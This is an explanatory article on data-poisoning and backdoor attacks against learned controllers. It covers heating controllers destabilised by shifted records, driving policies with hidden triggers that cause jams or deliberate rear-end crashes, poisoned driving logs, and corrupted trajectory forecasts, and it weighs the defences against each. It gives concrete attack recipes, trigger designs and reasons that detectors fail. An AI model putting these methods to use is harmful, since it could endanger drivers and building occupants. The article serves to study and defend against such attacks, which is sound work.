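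Few buildings use such controllers yet. MIT's *A Simpler Path to Occupant-Centric Control in Existing Buildings* (2026) attributes this to sensors and computing equipment that are often impractical to install in existing buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real one. Mulayim and colleagues counted just 43 days of earlier field tests in homes.

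### When poisoning makes a system unstable

Bad heating control wastes energy and causes discomfort, but instability is a more serious failure. Russo and Proutiere measured how often their attack caused instability in a flexible mechanical transmission, a standard test problem in control engineering. They used VRFT with 512 recorded points and a controller with six adjustable numbers, and ran 512 simulations for each setting.

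When the training commands were random, the strongest attack made 88.9% of the controllers unstable. It could change the commands by up to 20% and the measurements by up to 5.7%, relative to the size of each signal. When the training command was a single pulse, an attack with the same limits made only 1.56% of them unstable. Random noise added to the commands did little harm, so the damage came from how the attacker arranged the changes, not just their size.

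This result is awkward for engineers, who prefer varied commands because they reveal more about a system. Russo and Proutiere's own theory gives another reason to prefer them. They prove that the attack can move the controller's settings by no more than

‖*θ* − *θ′*‖ ≤ *γ* √*n* (‖*y*‖ *δ*ᵤ + ‖*u*‖ *δ*ᵧ)

where *θ* and *θ′* are the settings before and after the attack, *n* is the number of settings, *u* and *y* are the recorded commands and measurements, and *δ*ᵤ and *δ*ᵧ are the limits on changing them. The factor *γ* is smaller when the recorded signals are more informative. Varied commands should therefore make the settings harder to move, yet the simulations with varied commands became unstable more often. The two findings are compatible, since the bound limits how far the settings move and not whether the new settings are dangerous. Russo and Proutiere leave open whether informative data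 help an attacker to cause instability.

Almost no controller became unstable when the attacker changed only the measurements, not the commands. Russo and Proutiere therefore suggest that a strict check of the recorded commands could limit the damage. But this finding depends on the attacker being limited to small changes. Digge and colleagues prove that an attacker who makes larger changes can cause instability without altering the commands.

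### The theorem and its proof

The theorem from April 2026 concerns systems of the form

*x′* = *Ax* + *Bu*

where *x* is the current state, *u* is the command and *x′* is the state one step later. The state is a list of numbers, such as the temperatures of several rooms, and the matrices *A* and *B* describe how the state and the command affect the next state. The designer doesn't know *A* or *B*. They record *x*, *u* and *x′* many times, with commands varied enough to reveal the system's behaviour, and then compute a controller *u* = *Kx* that appears stable on those records.

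The attacker chooses a number *δ* and adds *δ* times the current state to each recorded next state. If *δ* is at least 2 in size, whether positive or negative, every controller of this form that looks stable on the false data is unstable in reality. The proof has five steps:

1. The attacker replaces each recorded *x′* with *x′* + *δx*. This requires only the recorded numbers, so the attacker doesn't need to know *A* or *B*.
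2. Since *x′* = *Ax* + *Bu*, the false records fit the system *x′* = (*A* + *δI*)*x* + *Bu* exactly. Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged when multiplied by it.
3. The designer picks a *K* that makes this false system stable. With the controller running, the false system multiplies the state by *A* + *δI* + *BK* at each step. Stability means that every eigenvalue of this matrix has a size below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a particular pattern of deviation is multiplied at each step.
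4. The real system multiplies the state by *A* + *BK*, which is the same matrix minus *δI*. If *μ* is an eigenvalue of the false system, the corresponding eigenvalue of the real system is *μ* − *δ*.
5. The size of *μ* − *δ* is at least the size of *δ* minus the size of *μ*. Since the first is at least 2 and the second is below 1, the result is always greater than 1, and the deviation grows.

The argument holds however the designer chose *K*, because it relies only on *K* having looked stable. Demanding a larger safety margin doesn't help, since that margin also applies to the false system.

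The number 2 comes from the width of the stable range. A system with one state is stable only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so a shift of 2 moves every value in that range outside it. Digge and colleagues also prove that a smaller shift cannot defeat every controller, though it may still defeat the one the designer chooses.

### A worked example

Let *x* be a room's deviation from its target temperature in degrees, and let the command *u* be the number of degrees by which the ventilation warms or cools the room in one step. Suppose the true system is *x′* = 0.9*x* + *u*, where *x′* is the deviation one step later. Without control, the deviation shrinks by 10% at each step.

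The attacker chooses *δ* = 2. If the room was 1°C too warm and the command was zero, the true next deviation was 0.9°C, and the attacker changes it to 2.9°C. Once every record has been changed this way, the data fit *x′* = 2.9*x* + *u*, which describes a room whose temperature moves further from the target at each step unless the commands counteract it.

The designer responds with a strong correction, *u* = −2.4*x*. Based on the false data, the deviation should halve at each step, because 2.9 − 2.4 = 0.5. In the real room, the multiplier is 0.9 − 2.4 = −1.5, so the deviation switches between too warm and too cold and grows by half at each step.

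| Step | No control | What the designer expects | Real room with the poisoned controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00°C | 1.00°C | 1.00°C |
| 1 | 0.90°C | 0.50°C | −1.50°C |
| 2 | 0.81°C | 0.25°C | 2.25°C |
| 3 | 0.73°C | 0.13°C | −3.38°C |
| 4 | 0.66°C | 0.06°C | 5.06°C |
| 5 | 0.59°C | 0.03°C | −7.59°C |

Leaving the room without a controller would have been better. If the designer had picked a different value that looked stable, such as *u* = −3.4*x*, the expected multiplier would have been −0.5 and the real one −2.5, which is worse.

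With a smaller shift of *δ* = 1, the outcome depends on which controller the designer chooses. The altered data then fit *x′* = 1.9*x* + *u*. The controller *u* = −2.4*x* looks stable, with a multiplier of −0.5, but the real multiplier is still −1.5, so the system is unstable. The controller *u* = −1.4*x* also looks stable, with a multiplier of 0.5, and it is stable in reality too, with a multiplier of −0.5.

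### What the theorem leaves out

The linear equation leaves out the limits of real equipment. If the ventilation could change the temperature by at most 1°C per step, the deviations in the example would stop growing and settle into a permanent swing of about half a degree on either side of the target. That would waste energy and wear out the equipment, but would hardly endanger anyone. The limits help here because a room's temperature tends to settle by itself. If a drone or a chemical process is unstable without control, its motors or valves may be too weak to bring it back once they reach their limits.

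The requirement that sensors record the full state is also hard to meet in a building. Much of the heat is in the walls and water pipes, and Yang and colleagues note that sensors capture only part of it. The KTH controller is also a different type, because it used past temperature errors instead of a full description of the state. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the same attack would destabilise the KTH apartment.

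Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated batch reactor with four state variables and a record of 15 steps. The design software reported a stable controller, but the real system diverged. The attack also worked when they added moderate measurement noise. These simulations confirm the mathematics in a more complicated case, but they still use a linear system with every state measured.

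### Whether a check would catch it

Digge and colleagues acknowledge that the alteration is large. In the example, it more than triples the temperature deviation after a step without heating. They suggest that an attacker who could estimate the system's most sensitive directions might need much smaller changes, but they leave this to future research. For now, an attacker can choose between the theorem's attack, which needs little knowledge but large changes, and Russo and Proutiere's, which makes smaller changes but requires knowledge of the design method and does not always succeed.

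The simple version of the attack can also make the records inconsistent. In a continuous record, each state appears twice, once as the result of one step and once as the start of the next. Suppose the true deviations are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The attacker changes the result of the first step to 2.9, but the second step still starts at 0.9. Comparing the two numbers would expose the attack. The simple version escapes this check only if the records consist of separate one-step experiments, or if the designer's software stores starting and resulting states in separate tables that nobody compares.

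Digge and colleagues therefore give a second version, which they call trajectory-compatible. It builds a complete false history in which every step starts where the last one ended. The history begins at the true initial state, keeps the true commands and fits the false system exactly. The same shift of 2 guarantees instability. The altered records will pass a check that they agree with one another, or that some linear system could have produced them.

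The false history still has to look physically possible, which is harder in this version because each false state builds on the last and the errors accumulate. With no heating commands, the true deviations in the example are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59°C. The false ones are 1, 2.9, 8.4, 24.4, 70.7 and 205°C, which is implausible for an unheated room. In the reactor simulation, the false record also moved far from the true one after a few steps.

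A designer can look for this without knowing the exact physics. An unheated room settles towards the temperature of its surroundings, so its own multiplier lies between −1 and 1. Adding or subtracting 2 always moves the multiplier outside that range, by the same arithmetic as in the proof. The designer can fit a simple model to the records and check whether the modelled room is unstable without control. If it is, something is wrong with the data or the experiment. The same check works for any linear system the designer knows is stable without control, provided noise doesn't obscure the result.

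This check can't help with a system that really is unstable without control, since an unstable result is then expected. It can also miss a smaller shift, which might still defeat the controller the designer chooses.

The check works because it uses a fact that is not in the dataset. Shinohara and colleagues prove that the dataset alone is not enough by showing that two different systems, one with honest records and one with poisoned records, can produce identical datasets. Knowing that the attacker altered only a few sensor records does not remove the problem. The researchers recommend that every measurement used in a strict safety limit be stored where an attacker cannot change it. In an apartment with a minimum safe temperature, that would include the room temperature readings.

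## A self-driving car trained among simulated drivers

Unlike the heating controller in the Stockholm study, which learned from records of an empty apartment, a driving policy has to learn among other drivers, because much of its job is responding to them. Practising among real drivers would be dangerous, so researchers fill a simulator with models of human drivers and let the policy learn there by trial and error. They have trained policies this way to clear traffic jams that have no visible cause.

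### Jams without an obstacle

In an experiment published in 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 drivers to go round a 230-metre circular track at a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first, according to *An accident?* (2008), the Institute of Physics' announcement of the result. Then small changes in speed spread round the track and briefly brought cars to a standstill, although nothing was blocking the road.

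The main cause of stop-and-go waves is the delay in human reactions. If a car suddenly slows from 8 to 6 metres per second and the driver behind reacts one second late, the gap between them shrinks by 2 metres. To restore the gap, the second driver has to go slower than 6 metres per second, for example at 5 metres per second for two seconds. The next driver then faces a drop of 3 metres per second instead of 2. The disturbance grows as it passes backwards from car to car, until a driver has to stop.

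### One steady car

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could control its own speed. Once a wave had formed, that car drove at close to the average speed of the traffic. It let the gap grow when the car ahead sped away, and closed the gap instead of braking when the car ahead braked, so the drivers behind had much less braking to react to.

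In the first run, a hand-written program kept the car at a speed the researchers chose and slowed it down only when the gap to the car ahead became too small. In the second, a trained person drove the same way without automation. In the third, a program calculated the right speed by averaging the car's speed over 38 seconds, about one lap.

| Measure (wave → best period under control) | Program, chosen speed | Trained person | Program, own average |
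| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Traffic flow (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

These figures are favourable, because each comes from the best period of a single run. The researchers had also told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the wave themselves. Still, whether the wave appeared clearly depended on the one car. In the first run, the wave came back when the researchers raised the chosen speed from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, which reduced the fuel saving by about a third, and again when they switched the controller off.

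*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test of the idea on the I-24 motorway near Nashville. A single car driving differently in one of four lanes made the traffic's speed more even. The controllers in both road experiments followed explicit rules, but the attacks described below target policies trained in simulation.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

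To train a policy in simulation, researchers need artificial drivers who create the same waves. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing set out in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It gives each driver's acceleration as

*dv/dt* = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s\**/*s*)²]

where the gap the driver wants, *s\**, is

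*s\** = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *v* | the car's speed | varies |
| *s* | gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | varies |
| Δ*v* | how fast the car is closing on the one ahead | varies |
| *v*₀ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| *T* | time gap the driver keeps | 1.6 seconds |
| *a* | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
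| *b* | comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| *s*₀ | gap in standing traffic | 2 metres |

The first two terms in the square brackets make the driver speed up towards *v*₀. The last term makes the driver brake when the actual gap is smaller than the desired gap.

For example, a driver doing 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, behind a car going at the same speed has a wanted gap of 2 + 10 × 1.6 = 18 metres, and settles almost exactly there. If the gap were only 9 metres, the last term would be 4 and the driver would brake at about 2.2 m/s². If the gap were 18 metres but the car ahead were doing 8 metres per second, the wanted gap would rise to 27 metres and the driver would brake at about 0.9 m/s².

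The formula has no explicit reaction delay, so the simulated driver sees the gap at once. The driver still takes time to change speed, and this lag can also make traffic unstable. Treiber and colleagues found that traffic became less stable when drivers accelerated more weakly or kept shorter time gaps. In their simulations, jams moved backwards at about 15 km/h, as stop-and-go waves do on real motorways.

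They also describe the model as collision-free, because its drivers brake in time. A policy that learns among such drivers gets no training with distracted ones, such as someone looking at a phone.

### Learning to clear the jam

*Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) presents software that connects reinforcement learning to a traffic simulator. In tests where 5 to 10% of the cars used a learned policy, traffic moved at least 40% faster on average than with human drivers alone. The policies also outperformed every known hand-designed controller on a single-lane ring.

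In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) trained a policy in a similar way before attacking it. They simulated 21 cars on a 230-metre ring road, with the Intelligent Driver Model controlling 20 cars and the policy controlling the other. The policy received the positions and speeds of its own car and the car ahead, and chose an acceleration. The reward favoured keeping all the cars close to a desired speed and avoiding changes of speed. After training, the policy removed the stop-and-go waves in about 50 seconds, leaving the cars at roughly 3.8 metres per second with gaps of about 5 metres.

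Training involved no human drivers or demonstrations. Whether braking earned a reward depended on how 20 simulated drivers, all copies of one formula, responded, so that formula was effectively the policy's only source of information about how people drive. If real drivers leave smaller gaps or brake later than the formula predicts, the policy has learned to drive in unrealistic traffic.

Someone could exploit this by altering the human model, since changing *T* would change every driver the policy meets. Wang and colleagues did not test this attack. The change would be fairly easy to detect here, because an engineer can check the formula's few parameters against measurements, as with the crossover model.

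### A trigger made of ordinary driving

Wang and colleagues recorded the action that the clean, working policy took in each of 80,000 traffic situations. They then added 800 situations paired with harmful actions, about 1% of the total, and retrained the policy on the mixture.

This attacker not only alters some data but also retrains the policy and gives it to the user, as a dishonest supplier or training contractor could. A company that trained its own policy in a simulator it trusted would not be exposed to this attack, but it might be exposed to a similar one if it later retrained the policy on outside data.

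The trigger is a particular combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Each value is ordinary, and so is the combination. The researchers measured how far the triggers lay from the average of the genuine data, using a scale that accounts for how speeds and gaps vary together. 99% of the genuine data fell within 26.98 of the average, while a typical trigger for causing congestion lay at 15.48 and a typical trigger for causing a crash at 8.8. The attacker activates the backdoor by driving the car in front at the right speed and distance, so the attack needs no sticker that someone could find and remove.

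The congestion attack used one kind of trigger to make the policy brake and another to make it accelerate. In the run the paper plots, the car ahead slowed slightly. The clean policy would have accelerated gently, at 0.18 m/s², but the poisoned one braked at 2.1 m/s². Five seconds later it met the second trigger and accelerated again. Within another 20 seconds stop-and-go waves had returned, and some cars stopped. The waves travel away from the car that started them, so drivers stuck in them would have trouble telling where the problem began.

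### The crash attack

The second attack makes the automated car rear-end the attacker's car. Wang and colleagues call it an insurance attack because many countries hold the driver behind responsible.

In one run, the automated car was travelling at 3.99 metres per second, 2.17 metres behind the attacker's car. The attacker was travelling at 2.23 metres per second, so the gap was closing at 1.76 metres per second. The poisoned policy accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and hit the attacker's car one second later. In the same test, the clean policy braked at 2.98 m/s². At that rate, the automated car matches the attacker's speed in about 0.6 seconds, and the gap shrinks by only half a metre. The attack caused a crash in all 20 runs, which had different starting conditions.

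On a two-lane ring, the poisoned car accelerated at just 0.09 m/s² before it crashed, whereas the clean policy braked at 0.98 m/s². Most of the harm came from the car's failure to brake. The crash blocked one lane and caused stop-and-go waves in the other.

The cars' speeds differed by only about 7 to 9 km/h at impact, which suits insurance fraud better than an attempt to injure someone. The study does not show whether the method would work at motorway speeds.

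The program in Stern's first run orders a stop whenever the gap falls below 4.5 metres plus an allowance for closing speed. At a closing speed of 1.76 metres per second, that limit is about 5.5 metres, so the program would have ordered a stop well before the gap shrank to 2.17 metres. An engineer can read and test that rule, but the learned policy consists of two layers of 256 artificial neurons, with no equivalent rule to inspect.

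### Clean performance and detection

When the attacker did not create a trigger, the poisoned policy cleared jams almost as well as the clean one. Its average total reward was 468.2, about 0.2% less than the clean policy's 469.2. The largest drop in any experiment was 1%. A buyer who tested how well the policy clears jams would have no reason to reject it.

Wang and colleagues also tried two methods for finding poisoned examples by examining the network's internal responses to the training data. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which those responses vary most and flags examples that lie unusually far along it, but the poisoned examples lay among the genuine ones. Activation clustering divides the responses into two groups, on the theory that poisoned examples will form their own group, but they didn't. A score for how cleanly the data split in two was 0.75 with poisoned examples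 and 0.74 without.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. When only 1% of the examples are poisoned, a score averaged over all of them would probably change little even if the poisoned ones did differ from the rest. Both methods were also developed for classifiers, which choose between categories, while this policy outputs an acceleration, so the researchers had to sort the examples into braking and accelerating before applying spectral signatures.

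Both methods also need examples of the trigger, but the attacker in this study supplies only the finished policy, so the buyer might have none to examine.

### Poisoning a driving log

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who never directly alters the policy. The attack targets offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed log rather than by trial and error. Each log entry records what the car observed, what it did and what reward it received. Earlier attacks poisoned a car's forecasts of other vehicles, but this one directly affects steering and braking.

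The attacker is a firm or worker that labels driving data. The attacker can read the whole log, add recordings, and change the actions and rewards in them, but doesn't know which learning method the developer will use. Chen and colleagues note that outside labelling is normal in the industry. The public driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the company Scale AI with labelling, and BDD100K used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

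This makes the attacker plausible, but perhaps too powerful. A firm hired to mark the positions of other cars has no obvious need to edit the steering commands, which the car records itself, or the rewards, which the developer can calculate. A developer who kept a protected copy of the commands could check the returned log against it. The attack is more realistic when a company buys a complete dataset.

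The trigger is a manoeuvre by other cars. Chen and colleagues tested three:

- two cars pass the target at the same time, one on each side
- one car passes on one side while another overtakes
- one car brakes suddenly ahead and to the left while another overtakes.

To produce examples of the manoeuvre, the researchers ran simulated cars that follow driving rules and kept the runs that matched a formal description of it, such as both cars reaching certain areas within a set time. In those recordings, they replaced the target car's correct action with a sudden left turn or sudden braking, and changed the reward to strengthen the association between the manoeuvre and the wrong action.

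### Near-misses

The first version of the attack was too easy to trigger, so the policy would probably fail its first test drive. It had learned to swerve when two cars passed together, but it also swerved when only one did, because the two situations gave it similar inputs.

Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding near-misses, which are recordings of similar manoeuvres in which the target car drives correctly. When the other cars did something similar to the trigger, the poisoned car failed to finish its route in 78 to 100% of tests without the near-misses and in 13% or fewer with them. The near-misses did not noticeably weaken the response to the real trigger.

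The near-misses also increase the amount of data the attacker has to supply. The paper gives a poisoning rate of 10%, but the attacker adds as many near-misses as poisoned recordings, so the attacker's true share of the data is closer to 20%. That is far more than the 1% in the traffic-jam study, and a developer might notice if a labelling firm returned so many extra recordings.

Chen and colleagues tried to restrict one trigger to cars passing at 60 mph, but the backdoor still responded at speeds from 25 to 80 mph.

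### Results for five policies

The tests took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on maps of three difficulty levels. The table shows how often the poisoned car failed to complete its route, first without the trigger and then with it. Each figure comes from 100 test drives.

| Policy | How it learns | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC | copies the recorded actions | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
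| BC-safe | copies only recordings with low safety costs | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
| BCQ | seeks reward but stays close to recorded actions | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| Coptidice | seeks reward with cautious estimates | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| CDT | seeks reward within safety limits | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

The attack worked best on Coptidice, which had driven best on two of the three maps before poisoning. The attack had no visible effect on how often BC completed the hard map, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as successful against all the methods.

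Training only on safe recordings did not help. BC-safe discards recordings with high safety costs, but the poisoned ones are short and have low costs, so it keeps them. CDT was somewhat more resistant, perhaps because it varies its actions and sometimes avoids the harmful one.

More complicated triggers were harder to teach. Against Coptidice, a single passing car and two cars passing together each caused failure in every test, while the combination of braking and overtaking caused failure in 56 to 90% of tests, depending on the map. However, a single car passes so often in ordinary traffic that people would soon notice the backdoor.

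Failure to finish is not quite the same as attack success, because a car can fail for other reasons. Even the clean Coptidice policy failed on 18% of drives on the hard map. After poisoning, it failed on 33% without any trigger, and for BCQ the figure rose from 0% to 37%. This backdoor was much less discreet than the one in the traffic-jam policy. A developer with no clean version to compare might still blame the map. (Some of the paper's other tables appear to swap the medium and hard maps, so the exact figure for each of those two is uncertain.)

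### Two defences during training

Smoothing averages each recorded action with its neighbours, which makes sudden commands gentler. It worked well against sudden braking, reducing failures with the trigger from 100% to between 21 and 31%. On the two harder maps, that is close to how often the poisoned car failed without the trigger. Smoothing did not help against the sudden left turn, and the car still failed every time. Chen and colleagues suggest that turning involves both steering and speed, which smoothing may not handle well.

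The other defence, DP-SGD, limits how much any one example can change the policy during training and adds random noise. It is meant to stop a few unusual examples from having a large effect. With DP-SGD, the car failed in every test for both harmful actions. Each poisoned recording apparently had no unusually large effect on the policy, and there were many of them, at 10% of the data.

### What each attacker must control

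| | Traffic-jam policy (Wang and colleagues) | Driving log (Chen and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the car is in use | the data and the retraining | the log, including actions and rewards |
| Share of training examples | about 1% | 10%, plus as many near-misses |
| On the road | one car directly ahead | usually two coordinated cars |
| Harm | a jam or a slow rear-end collision | a sudden left turn or sudden braking |

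Chen's attacker needs less access to the developer's work but must supply more data and, usually, find a second driver. The crash attack is also riskier for the attackers, since somebody has to sit in a car that is about to be hit, while Chen's drivers are supposed to stay clear and look unremarkable.

Both attackers must also hope that nobody performs the trigger by accident. Chen and colleagues looked for their manoeuvres in recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006. Two cars passed together in 0.13% of passing events, which they consider rare. It is rare for a single car, which would meet the trigger about once every 38 days if other cars passed it 20 times a day. But a fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet it about 26 times a day. The operator would soon discover the backdoor, but would learn about it from cars swerving in traffic.

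### What the simulations leave untested

Neither study put a poisoned policy in a real car. Chen and colleagues leave physical tests to future work and argue that the triggers are feasible because the simulated cars obey realistic limits on steering and acceleration. This supports the claim that attackers could drive the manoeuvre, but doesn't show that a real car would detect it the same way. Their policy receives clean measurements from the simulator, not raw camera images or laser scans. When they deleted 5% of the simulated laser readings to imitate fog, the trigger still caused Coptidice to fail 89% of the time, but real sensor errors are more varied.

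The trigger for the traffic-jam policy may be more fragile, since it depends on particular speeds and a gap of a few metres. An attacker would have to produce those conditions in traffic while the target's sensors made small errors.

The congestion attack is also more effective on the ring, because a wave on a closed loop keeps coming back to the same cars. Treiber and colleagues show that on an open road, within a certain range of traffic densities, disturbances grow but eventually move out of the stretch and leave smooth traffic behind. The same attack on a motorway might cause a jam that passes, or one that lasts for hours if the road is already close to capacity.

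The simulation may also understate the danger of an attack. Drivers who follow the Intelligent Driver Model brake in time when the car ahead slows sharply. Some real drivers would not, so an attack that only causes congestion on the simulated ring could cause collisions on a real road.

Neither study added a safety filter. A filter that forced the car to brake whenever the gap to the car ahead was closing too fast would probably have prevented the rear-end crashes. It would be less useful against the congestion attack, because there the policy brakes and accelerates only at rates that are normal in traffic.

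## Forecasting what other road users will do

The attacks in the traffic-jam and driving-log studies changed the poisoned car's own steering or speed. Many self-driving cars use one program to forecast where other road users will go and another to plan a path around them. An attacker who poisons the forecasts doesn't need to tamper with the planner, because a sound planner can still produce a dangerous plan from a false forecast.

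### From a recent path to a plan

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the usual arrangement. Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, with the position and speed of each. A forecasting model takes the last second or two of their movement, together with a map of the road, and outputs where each will be over the next several seconds. The planner then looks for the commands that

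minimise *J*₀ + *J*₁ + … + *J*_N, subject to *z*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*z*ₖ, *u*ₖ)

Here *z*ₖ is the car's position and speed at step *k*, *u*ₖ is the steering and acceleration command, and *f* describes how the car responds. The cost *J* rises when the car strays from its route, moves jerkily or makes slow progress. The plan must also stay within the limits of the steering and brakes. Finally, it must avoid the places where other road users are forecast to be, and these will be wrong if the forecast is poisoned.

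Nobody can be sure what another driver intends, so most models output several possible paths with a probability for each. A simple planner uses only the most probable path. A contingency planner prepares for several, for instance by holding its speed while making sure it could still brake if the car alongside cut in.

Training data for these models is easy to produce because each recording supplies both the input and the correct answer. The first two seconds of a clip are the input, and the next six show what each road user did. The paths are lists of coordinates, so an attacker with access to the dataset can change the later path recorded for a driver by editing a few numbers.

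### Measuring a forecast's error

Researchers usually score a forecast in two ways. Average displacement error is the distance between the forecast position and the true one, averaged over all time steps. Final displacement error is that distance at the last step.

Suppose a car drives straight on at 10 metres per second. A model predicts two possible paths for the next three seconds: one where the car brakes and one where it speeds up slightly.

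| Time | True distance | Braking forecast | Error | Faster forecast | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 10 m | 8 m | 2 m | 10 m | 0 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 13 m | 7 m | 21 m | 1 m |
| 3 s | 30 m | 15 m | 15 m | 33 m | 3 m |

The braking forecast has an average error of 8 metres and a final error of 15 metres, compared with 1.3 metres and 3 metres for the faster one.

Public benchmarks often count only the best of several forecasts, which here would give the model a score of 1.3 metres. The braking forecast would not affect the score, even if the model gave it the highest probability and the planner acted on it. A backdoor that corrupts only some of the forecasts could therefore leave this score unchanged.

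### Teaching a model to forecast braking

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one car's manoeuvre could change the forecast for another. The experiments used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The forecasting model was Autobot, a neural network with published code.

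The attacker in their study can alter part of the training data, including the recorded futures, but cannot influence the training itself. Later, the attacker performs the trigger manoeuvre while driving near the victim. The manoeuvre must be one a real car can do without endangering the attacker. The researchers paired it with a false future for the target, the car whose path the model forecasts. This false future was braking in most experiments and a right turn in others.

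They compared four types of trigger:

- a position, such as a car about 25 metres ahead of the target or behind it
- a change of speed, such as braking, by a car anywhere nearby
- coordinated behaviour, in which an added car copies the movements of another
- a combination of position and change of speed.

A trigger based only on a car's position worked badly. With 10% of the data poisoned, the forecasts were still 5.6 to 5.9 metres from the false path on average. The original data already contained many cars in those positions whose neighbours had not braked, so the model was learning from contradictory examples. Ordinary traffic would also keep setting off such a trigger by accident.

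Braking at a random position was no better. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the model's average error in normal traffic rose from 3.5 metres to more than 5 metres, which a developer would probably notice. A rarer pattern of slowing, speeding up and slowing again did less damage to normal forecasts, but the attacker would have to reproduce it at set speeds.

The coordinated-behaviour trigger worked very well, but it needs two cars driving in step. The combined trigger worked about as well and needs only one car, so Messaoud and colleagues studied it most closely.

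### What a 5% poisoning rate did

With the combined trigger, poisoning 5% of the training data (about 1,600 of 32,186 examples) was enough. The table shows how far the forecasts were from what the target really did.

| False future | Average error, before → after | Final error, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braking | 3.5 m → 6.7 m | 8.1 m → 16.4 m |
| Right turn | 3.5 m → 4.6 m | 8.0 m → 11.7 m |

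The researchers measured how far the forecasts were from both the true path and the attacker's false path, because a model that was generally inaccurate would also show a larger error against the true path. At a 5% poisoning rate, the model forecast the false braking about as accurately as it forecast real movements in normal traffic. Its error on clean data rose by less than a metre.

The trigger also worked when the attacker's car was behind the target. Drivers respond mainly to what is in front of them, so a car braking behind the target should hardly change the forecast. But the model learns correlations in the training data even if they make no sense as driving behaviour. An attacker therefore has more choice about where to drive, and an investigator might not think to connect a false forecast for the target with a car braking behind it.

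The trigger may be easier to notice than the position suggests. In the researchers' formula, the attacker's car brakes to a standstill in two seconds. From 36 km/h, that is a deceleration of 5 m/s², which is hard braking, and the attacker would have to do it with other traffic behind.

Evasion attacks can also mislead a forecasting model. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several, including AdvDO, which misleads the planner by constructing a plausible path for another car. These attacks exploit errors the model already makes, whereas in poisoning the attacker chooses in advance which manoeuvre will cause which error.

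### False turns are easier to find than false braking

One way to find poisoned examples is to check each car's recorded future path against the map to see whether it leaves the road. About 5% of the clean examples included a car leaving the road. That share rose to 9% when 10% of the data contained false right turns, and to about 17% when 30% did. It stayed below 5% with false braking, because a braking car keeps to its lane.

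Even for turns, the check is weaker than it looks. The figures imply that only about 45% of the false turns left the road. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the overall share leaving the road would be about 7%, which a developer could easily mistake for normal variation. An attacker could also keep only the false turns that stay on the road.

Messaoud and colleagues also tried hiding part of the data during training, so that the model could not rely on any one car. They concluded that this does not remove the threat, and at a poisoning rate of 30% the model still learned the backdoor. The results at 10% were better. When the researchers hid each of the other cars with a probability of 75%, the forecasts with the trigger were 7.5 metres from the false path, only about a metre closer than those of a model trained without poisoned data. The average error in normal traffic rose by roughly 10 centimetres.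 They did not report this test at 5%, where it would matter most.

### How many examples to inspect

Their most promising defence was to have a person look at the data. A clustering program first groups similar future paths, and the person inspects a few examples from each group. If a share *p* of a group is poisoned, the chance that *n* randomly chosen examples are all clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The researchers accepted a 1% chance of missing the attack. If half the group is poisoned, seven examples are enough, because 0.5⁷ is 0.008.

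| Share of the group that is poisoned | Examples to inspect |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |

Messaoud and colleagues added up the groups and found that a person would need to inspect fewer than 200 of 9,041 examples, even at a poisoning rate of 5%.

Clustering is unnecessary, though, if 5% of the whole dataset is poisoned, because 90 examples drawn at random have a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned example. It would be more useful against a much smaller attack. If only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, someone would have to check about 4,600 random examples for the same chance of finding one, but only seven from a group in which half the examples were poisoned. Clustering would also help someone remove the rest of the poison after finding the first example.

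The calculation uses the true share of poisoned examples in each group, which a real inspector would not know. It also assumes that the inspector recognises a poisoned example on sight. This is reasonable if the example shows a car turning off the road into a building, but doubtful if it shows a car slowing down for no obvious reason, since real drivers do this when they look for a parking space or miss a turning.

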